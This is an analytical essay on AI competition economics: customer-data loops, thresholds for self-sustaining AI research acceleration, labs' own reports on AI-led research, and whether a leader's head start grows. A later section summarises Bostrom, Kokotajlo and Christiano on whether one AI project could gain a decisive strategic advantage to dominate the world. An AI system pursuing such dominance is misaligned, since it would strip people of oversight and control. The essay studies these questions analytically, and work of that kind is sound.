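Each tenfold increase in data adds between 1.4 and 2 percentage points, but the value of one more search falls by a factor of about nine from one row to the next. A search engine with ten times as many searches as its rival would therefore be about 2 points ahead, and would keep that lead if both grew at the same rate. On such a curve, the quality gap widens only if the leader's share of the data keeps rising.

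Other studies give similar results. He and colleagues (2017) found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on this curve. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 on the curve. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, but they call this analysis more speculative than their experiment, partly because it covers only new search terms.

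The experiment recruited 2,354 people who used search engines on desktop computers and recorded their searches through a browser extension. Before it began, 96 per cent of them used Google for most of their searches. The researchers divided them at random into a control group and three others:

- One group had to choose a default search engine and received help in setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Bing.
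- Another received an offer of payment, usually 10 dollars, to use Bing for two weeks. At 10 dollars, 58 per cent of the Google users accepted, and 33 per cent of those who switched kept Bing when they later chose again without payment.
- The last received 10 dollars to make Bing their default for two days, with no further instructions. Of the Google users, 81 per cent accepted, and 46 per cent of those who accepted were still using Bing two months later. Some of them preferred it by then, and others had forgotten to switch back.

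Most users stayed with Google because they thought it was better, had little experience of Bing, or did not pay attention, not because switching was hard. The researchers put the switching cost at less than one cent and estimate that 34 per cent of users never reconsider their search engine. They also estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if every user paid attention and knew the true quality of both search engines.

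The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the paid users by reversing the order of its results. Those users rated its quality lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. A customer-data loop is hard to start if users barely respond to a visible drop in quality.

Both links of the loop are weak in this market. When Allcott and colleagues simulated the complete loop, feedback from data increased the effect of other changes on market shares by only about 1 per cent. In their simulations, forcing Google to share its click data with Bing left Google's market share at 88.9 per cent. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, and three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research. Another has consulted for Google in litigation.

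These figures fit established products better than new ones. Bing already has enough data for most common searches and falls short mainly on rare ones. Each search is worth hundreds of times more to a start-up with no users, and a lack of data could keep such a firm out of the market altogether. Users might also respond more strongly to quality when a product's mistakes waste hours of their work, as bad code does.

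### More data in Amazon's forecasts

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined a different kind of data, the sales records Amazon uses to forecast demand for each product. Theory suggests that forecast errors fall in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. In the data, a longer sales history improved the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference.

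Selling a million products therefore does little by itself to help a shop forecast sales of garden rakes. Having sold the same rake for years does help, and a newcomer can build up that sales history only by waiting. But if the theory is right about T, the benefit shrinks over time. When the newcomer has 100 weeks of sales, the time part of the error is 0.100 for the newcomer and 0.082 for a firm that started 50 weeks earlier. After another 150 weeks, the figures are 0.063 and 0.058. The newcomer is still 50 weeks behind, but the gap in error has shrunk by more than two-thirds.

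### Whether chatbots have such a loop

Hagiu and Wright list chatbots among the products that learn from customer data. The Technology Policy Institute's *Evidence-Driven Policy Frameworks to Unlock the Power of Data* says that the rule "better data, better results", familiar from recommendation systems and advertising, now appears to hold for generative AI too. Chatbots meet some of the conditions for a network effect in Hagiu and Wright's model. They run in the cloud, so their makers can improve them at any time, and they can remember a user's preferences while also learning from everyone else's conversations.

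However, Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to rate answers, and released a new model only every few months. If so, the companies behind the large chatbots had the customers and the data but did not use them to improve their models quickly. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, written for managers, Hagiu and Wright argue more generally that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

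One obstacle is that conversations give a poorer signal than code. A developer who accepts a suggestion and keeps it for a month has shown that it was useful. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom and then closes the window may be satisfied, misled or bored. A model that learns to please users will also not necessarily become more accurate. Longer tasks might help, because a user can judge a finished piece of work as a whole. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer.

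Cursor gives some idea of how far a strong feedback loop with customers can take a firm. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. It beat both at their default settings, where they scored 61.6 and 59.2. Composer 2.5 cost 0.44 dollars per task on average in its fast mode, about a tenth of the 4.14 dollars for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor therefore roughly matched two leading models, though on a benchmark it had designed itself.

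Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that result came from its customers. Cursor had been building on open-weight models from the Chinese firm Moonshot, which anyone can download. It also depended on larger developers for other models in its editor, which left it exposed when OpenAI moved to withdraw its own. Customer data probably helped Cursor make a good, cheap model for its own users, but the published evidence doesn't show that the data gave it a growing lead over rivals.

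## AI that speeds up the development of its successor

Cursor needs customers to improve its product. A laboratory that uses its models for AI research can improve them before it sells anything, provided it has researchers, computing power and a model good enough to help. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this research loop must be for AI progress to keep speeding up when the numbers of staff and chips stop growing.

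### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A laboratory can make a more capable model by training it with more computing power or by finding better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in algorithms, and it doubles when a laboratory can reach a given level of ability with half the computing power. In 2026, training a model to the standard of GPT-2 took about 1/700 of the time it took in 2019, when GPT-2 was released.

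More able models help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next models more able. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, even machines that design better machines might not cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected.

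The outcome depends on three numbers. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if a laboratory does 1 per cent more research. The response of ability is how much more able the models become when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The response of research effort is how much more research the laboratory gets done when its models become 1 per cent more able. Research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the experiments they run. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

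return to research × response of ability × response of research effort > 1.

Suppose a laboratory hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10 per cent. If the product of the three numbers is 0.5, the better models that result add another 5 per cent, the next models add 2.5 per cent, and so on, until research effort is about 20 per cent higher, twice the increase from hiring alone. If the product is 1.2, the additions are 12 per cent, 14.4 per cent and 17.3 per cent, and they keep growing.

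### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research because progress and effort have grown at about the same rate. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the laboratories' staff and experimental computing power have also roughly tripled every year.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In past models, doubling the computing power used in training has come with a gain of about 4.5 points. The formula uses the equivalent figure of 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. They assume that better algorithms raise ability as much as an equivalent amount of extra computing power.

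There is almost no direct evidence on the response of research effort. They therefore treat it as an unknown, *x*, and calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* > 0.15.

To pass the test, a firm would need one more point on the index to raise its research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

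A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The product is then about 0.56, so a 10 per cent increase in research effort would grow to about 23 per cent and stop there.

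The calibration is "very loose" and a first draft, according to a note for METR by two of the paper's authors. A different value for the return to research could by itself change the result. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from a factor of 1.5 to 10, depending partly on which models and which stages of training they cover. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.) The last column of the table applies the same formula to each estimate, assuming research effort still triples every year.

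| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, frontier models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training, newer estimate | 7% |

If the newest estimate is right, the observed 9 per cent is already enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the required *x*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, *x* must be about 23 per cent.

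The fourfold gain is also doubtful. It is the median answer of 130 employees who were using Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey by the company was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely, because it would mean that Anthropic would be as happy with Mythos as with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

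Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. If output exactly doubled over 16 points, the gain would be only 4 per cent per point. Researchers' time is also just one part of research effort, so total effort rises by less than their output does.

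But *x* is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the newest models.

*x* can also be estimated without surveys. Under standard assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3 that measures the value of better models relative to more copies of them. If that number is about 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once running AI took up about half of a laboratory's research budget, but if it is about 0.15, even the entire budget would barely be enough. The laboratories do not publish the share, and the range comes from a 2023 study of much older models.

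### Bottlenecks and spurts

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, six for people to plan, program and analyse it and four for chips to run it. If AI makes the human part ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.6 days. Even if AI makes the human part instant, the experiment still takes four days, so it can never go more than 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic calls this Amdahl's law, after a rule in computing, and its own shortage of human code reviewers is an example. Chips may become a tighter limit than people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of models.

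The need for human judgement could also be a limit, though the models are already very good when they have a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

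A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found points in their own work where someone had taken a detour, and showed models everything up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. It rated Mythos Preview's step better in 64 per cent of 129 cases, against 51 per cent for the company's best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had chosen cases in which the person's decision left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' steps better only about 20 per cent of the time.

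A shortage of good data could also slow the loop. Some researchers think most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain. Others think better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using $50 million of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. A further tenfold improvement saves only $4.5 million more, and the total never falls below $50 million. Progress would be very fast at first, then stall until AI could improve the other step. A rival that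 judged the leader by its results during the spurt would overestimate its eventual lead.

An experiment by METR researchers gives some evidence of this pattern. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human contributors, who spent roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run.

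### Gains that may not reach a shop or a bank

To speed up the development of its successor, an AI needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow abilities, and these are the only abilities that count in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while most customers noticed little change.

The narrow abilities probably include more than AI research. A computer can check quickly whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, so a model can practise such tasks millions of times. A bank may have to wait years to learn which small firms will repay a five-year loan. Alder's delivery planner could practise in a simulation, but someone would first have to find out how long drivers spend looking for a parking space. Faster research would help the bank and Alder less than it would help a software company.

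An Anthropic project shows how AI agents' success can be limited to a well-defined task. In April 2026 the company gave Claude-based agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about 18,000 dollars. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

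An AI that is good only at improving algorithms could still help ordinary customers. It might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and that would help the bank, which has few examples of each kind of default. How much the research loop helps ordinary customers therefore depends on which improvements it finds, and nobody can predict that from how fast the loop runs.

### The money loop

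A laboratory with a better model earns more, can buy more chips, and can use them to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop in both a whole economy and a single firm, and regard it as obviously under way in AI firms. A single firm has an advantage because it can usually buy more chips without driving up their price, whereas the price may well rise if all the laboratories expand at once.

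If a firm's computing power grows in proportion to its revenue, this loop has a threshold much like the earlier one. Each extra point on the index would have to raise revenue by about 15 per cent for the money loop alone to sustain acceleration. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing faster. If a firm's models gained 15 points in a year while its revenue tripled, revenue would rise by about 7 per cent per point. That figure probably overstates how much better models raise revenue, since some of the growth comes from customers who are only now starting to buy AI.

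Investors pay for most of the laboratories' spending because they expect future revenue. This lets a laboratory buy chips long before its customers have paid for them, but its budget could collapse if investors changed their minds. Even with investors' money, the money loop is slower than the research loop, partly because data centres take time to build. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

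Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration might be strong enough together. Tom Davidson and three colleagues worked out how to combine them in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues use their method. With the rough figures above, the research loop contributes 0.56 and the money loop about 0.48, for a total slightly above the threshold of 1. Revenue would also buy chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which would raise the total further. These sums rest on inflated estimates of staff productivity and of how much revenue depends on better models, so they can't show that any firm has passed the threshold, only that a firm could be closer to it than the 9 per cent figure suggests.

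Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated in an earlier Forethought paper that algorithmic progress would not sustain itself without additional loops of this kind. One possible loop that needs no revenue is for AI to improve the software that runs AI models, so that the same chips do the work of more AI researchers.

Sceptics reply that better algorithms may be of little use without more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent progress in algorithms had been much faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme version of this idea, ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with both at 10 scores 100. If AI raises its algorithmic efficiency to 1,000, it still scores 100, but then doubling its computing power raises the score to 400. In that case, automated research could not substitute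 for buying more chips.

Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large models because they knew models were about to get larger. A laboratory that could not get more chips might look for methods that worked well without them, as university researchers already do. Nobody has settled how far research can replace computing power, and one attempt to estimate it from changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive. The NanoGPT result counts against the software-running loop in particular, because it suggests that there is soon less for extra AI labour to improve.

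### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the AI "leading", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the measured work was at AL5.

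Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads comes from the company's own ratings, which it bases on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The share also does not measure speed. If the work Claude leads took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

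In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Like Anthropic's index, OpenAI's claim is about what the AI can do and gives little indication of how much faster new models arrive.

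Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the limits of its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's report as less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two and a higher factor considered plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

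METR published its own assessment on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

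METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI's contribution would account for an increase to about 1.7 times. Most of that contribution came from people working with AI, not from AI doing research by itself.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder ones. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Even if a firm has sped up, its rivals lose ground only if they have sped up less.

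Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and he promised an analysis by the company.

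Employees gave METR much larger figures. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling between two models would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer one scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence, and even if each person's gain were real, the company as a whole would not speed up by the same amount.

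A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic may have sped up partly because it put far more computing power into running AI agents. If so, progress could settle at the faster pace or slow down again once that computing power stopped growing. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects much more acceleration and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers are not confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic showed them more data.

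## Whether a head start grows or shrinks

Even if a leading laboratory and its rival speed up equally, a six-month lag between them becomes a larger gap in ability. The increase depends on how quickly ability doubles.

Suppose ability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind. The leader's ability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. For a lag of six months, the figures are:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's ability relative to the follower's | Lag that would keep the gap at 1.7 times |
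|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 3 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1.5 months |

When progress speeds up, the gap grows unless the follower shortens its lag in the same proportion as the doubling time shrinks.

If a follower stays six months behind the leader and the doubling time falls suddenly from eight months to two, the gap widens gradually, because at first the leader has built most of its lead at the old pace. The leader is 2.8 times as capable as the follower two months after the change, and 8 times as capable after six months.

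### What the length of tasks shows

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates, including Anthropic's in June 2026, were nearer four months. At four months, if the leading laboratory's model handles 12-hour tasks, a follower six months behind would have a model that handles tasks of a little over four hours.

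The horizon tracks the best model at each date, whichever company made it, so a short doubling time can occur with a large lead or none at all. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is least certain for the newest models.

A task twice as long need not be worth twice as much to a customer. If customers would pay 3 per cent more for each doubling in task length, they would pay about 2 per cent more for a product six months ahead when the horizon doubles every eight months, 4.5 per cent more when it doubles every four months and 9 per cent more when it doubles every two. The price gap still grows as progress speeds up, but much less than the gap in task length.

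### Bostrom's decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. A firm needs a much smaller advantage to take its rivals' customers, but it faces the same question of whether its lead will last.

*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that whether a lead is decisive depends on how long AI takes to rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the past, he noted, leading projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the rise takes decades, many projects go through it together, but if it takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. Bostrom argued that even a runner-up that starts its rise before the leader finishes could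 be far behind when the leader does finish, because the leader's progress is fastest in the last stretch. *The polarity problem* likewise compares how fast the first powerful AI gains power with the lag before the second.

Grace pointed out that an extremely capable AI need not give its maker control. The company might sell it to many organisations, each of which would use it for its own purposes, as usually happens with new technology. She thought the inventor of writing, for example, would have been unwise to keep it secret in the hope of taking power.

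### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Bostrom's case is strongest when AI improves very suddenly. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that gradual progress could also produce a decisive lead. Kokotajlo assumes that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same superiority.

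Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without doing more research than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use every public idea and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries, and having more ideas helps it find new ones faster. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

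He expected leaks and sales to cut the leader's advantage to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His own multiples give only 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well below the 30 years his comparison with past wars requires.

He later found a more serious mistake himself, which was that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The doubling table shows the same pattern, with a fixed lag and a growing gap. But if most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, it works like a strong wind behind both cars, and the lag in time shrinks.

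Whether a head start grows or shrinks can depend on whether it is measured in time or in ideas. In an example with invented numbers, a leader has 1,100 ideas and a follower has 1,000. The follower learns 100 a year, so it is a year behind. Then progress speeds up tenfold. Each year 900 new ideas become public, and the leader finds another 100 that it keeps secret. The follower learns only the public ideas, but it can now gain the 100 it lacks in less than six weeks. A year later the leader has 2,100 ideas and the follower has 1,900, which is a lag of less than three months. The leader's advantage in ideas, however, has risen from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent, and in the long run it approaches 11 per cent.

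That long-run figure depends on how much of the new progress the leader keeps to itself, not on the original head start. If the leader found 300 of each year's 1,000 ideas in secret and the other 700 became public, its advantage would approach 43 per cent. Kokotajlo's revised argument relies on this kind of concentration. He still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. But he was noticeably less sure of the whole argument, and said he was confused about why history seemed to contain so many rapid takeovers.

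### Christiano's near-equal rivals

Kokotajlo had started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of an accelerated Industrial Revolution, but Christiano himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a guest piece in Grace's summary, he argued that inventors usually sell or lease a new technology because it earns more when more people use it, so larger groups use it too and overtake the small group that invented it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

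In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano added that a project must buy chips, energy and other firms' inventions. He argued that a project that keeps its technology to itself earns less than rivals that sell theirs, so it can buy less and falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors could support a secretive project for several years. Christiano thought this less likely when the whole economy was growing very fast, since a rival that reinvested its revenue would soon have much more money. He agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others.

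Christiano also argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely able AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that can do almost as much. The leader would then have several near-equal rivals, and the world would have changed a great deal before the best system arrived. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a small shortfall in technology can make an enormous difference in results. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

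Amazon is a good example of a very unequal market, but it supports Yudkowsky less well on speed, because the company built its position over many years through warehouses, low prices and customer habit as well as better ideas. Christiano's 10,000-fold figure is far too demanding for competition between firms, since OpenAI could take Anthropic's customers without outproducing the world. His argument about selling does apply to firms, because a laboratory that withholds its best model gives up revenue that its rivals can collect.

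### Whether knowledge leaks faster

Most of this disagreement is about the copying rate. In the garden shop example, the quality gap levels off at *a*/*c*, the speed difference divided by the copying rate. With *a* at 1 and *c* at one sixth, the limit is 6 points. If progress becomes four times as fast, *a* rises to 4. The limit is then 24 points if the copying rate stays the same, 12 if it doubles, and 6 if it quadruples.

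Kokotajlo argued that leaks would hardly speed up, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. His main example was the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own atomic bomb. A counterexample is Britain, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project. That is plausible, but both examples involve technologies very different from AI, and nobody in the debate measured a rate of leakage.

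Some knowledge spreads no faster when research speeds up. An engineer who moves to a rival still has to resign, start a new job and explain what she knows. Her information also goes out of date sooner. If ability doubles every two months, what she learned six months ago is three doublings old. By contrast, a rival can start querying a new product the day it goes on sale, and better AI tools probably speed that up.

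A rival that obtains the leader's secrets may also be unable to use them right away. In the comments below Grace's summary, one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might have different computing equipment, or might take a while to accept that its own method was worse. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent receives a model stolen by Chinese spies but still falls behind because it has far less computing power.

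Knowledge probably leaks faster when progress is faster, but the leaks speed up less than the progress does. If so, the leader's margin would grow during an acceleration, and most for a laboratory that kept both its methods and its best models private.

### Who has more reason to spend

A lead also depends on how hard each firm tries to keep or overturn it. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defined a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn by investing in research minus the profit it would earn otherwise. A firm's existing profits can therefore weaken its incentive to invest.

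Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns $10 million a year. A new product would raise the yearly profit of whoever controlled the market to $12 million. If nobody else can develop it, the monopolist gains only $2 million a year, whereas a newcomer that took over the market would gain all $12 million. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) credits this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that a monopolist may invest too little because a new product partly replaces the profits it already has.

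The monopolist's calculation changes if a rival will develop the product first unless the monopolist prevents it. Suppose that if the rival succeeds, the two firms will compete on price and earn 4 million each. The monopolist would earn 12 million by winning and 4 million by losing, so it has 8 million at stake, while the rival has only 4 million. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery concluded in 1982 that the monopolist would outspend the rival to keep its position. According to Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), their thesis applies even if the monopolist is worse at research than its potential rivals. The result holds because one firm alone earns more (12 million) than two competitors together (8 million).

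Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the newcomer may have the stronger incentive when nobody knows how long the research will take. The monopolist collects its 10 million a year until somebody succeeds, so spending more on research partly brings forward the end of its own profits, while the newcomer has no such profits to lose. The effect is clearest for a drastic innovation, one so good that the old product can no longer compete. Either firm would then gain the same 12 million by winning, but only the monopolist earns anything in the meantime. The incentive to pre-empt a rival is strongest when the innovation is not drastic, as *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* also notes.

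An established firm has less reason to hurry toward a drastic innovation, such as a self-improving AI that made every rival's product worthless. This applies more to Google, whose web search profits a chatbot might replace, than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no comparable older business. The incentive also depends on how open the race is. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, found that the leader has more incentive to invest than any outsider if anyone can enter and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. He argues that a market in which firms constantly overtake one another must have hidden barriers to entry. In AI, the cost of training a frontier model would be an obvious candidate.

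### When the leader's margin grows

These economic models mostly treat research as a contest for one prize, but AI laboratories build one AI model after another, and what they learn from one usually helps with the next. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, if past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, no firm can get ahead and all of them compete hard until one makes the discovery, but if progress is entirely predictable, a tiny lead can be enough to end the race. The follower gives up because it knows that the leader can match any increase in its spending and still finish first, and the leader can then relax.

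The follower has a reason to continue if it might jump ahead, for example by finding a better method, and AI research offers many such chances. A firm in second place still earns money from customers, too. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies of other industries, published between 1995 and 2004, in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. At least one of the studies also found that defending a position reduced the incentive to innovate.

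Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1993) studied whether the gap between two firms that compete indefinitely tends to grow or shrink. They found that it tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits. The reason is similar to Gilbert and Newbery's, and an example of two laboratories with invented profits can illustrate it.

A lead tends to grow when the leader has more at stake in the next round than the follower. Suppose one laboratory is a step ahead of another. If it wins the next round, it will be two steps ahead and earn 10 million dollars a month, while the follower will earn nothing. If the follower wins, they will be level. Suppose also that level firms cut prices until each earns only 3 million. The leader then has 7 million at stake and the follower 3 million, so the leader tries harder and the gap tends to grow. If instead customers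 have different tastes, so that level firms can each earn 6 million, the leader has 4 million at stake and the follower 6 million, and the gap tends to close. The leader has more at stake exactly when the two firms' combined earnings are higher with one firm two steps ahead (10 million) than with both level (6 million in the first case, 12 million in the second).

Fierce price competition between similar models would help a leader pull away, because a close race would be unprofitable and the leader would have more to gain from widening the gap. If one laboratory is better at programming and another at writing, each can profit from its own customers, and the leader has less to gain from widening the gap. The different strengths of the leading laboratories in 2026 suggest that they are closer to this second case, though customers could still come to treat the models as interchangeable.

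### A simulation of closed and open research

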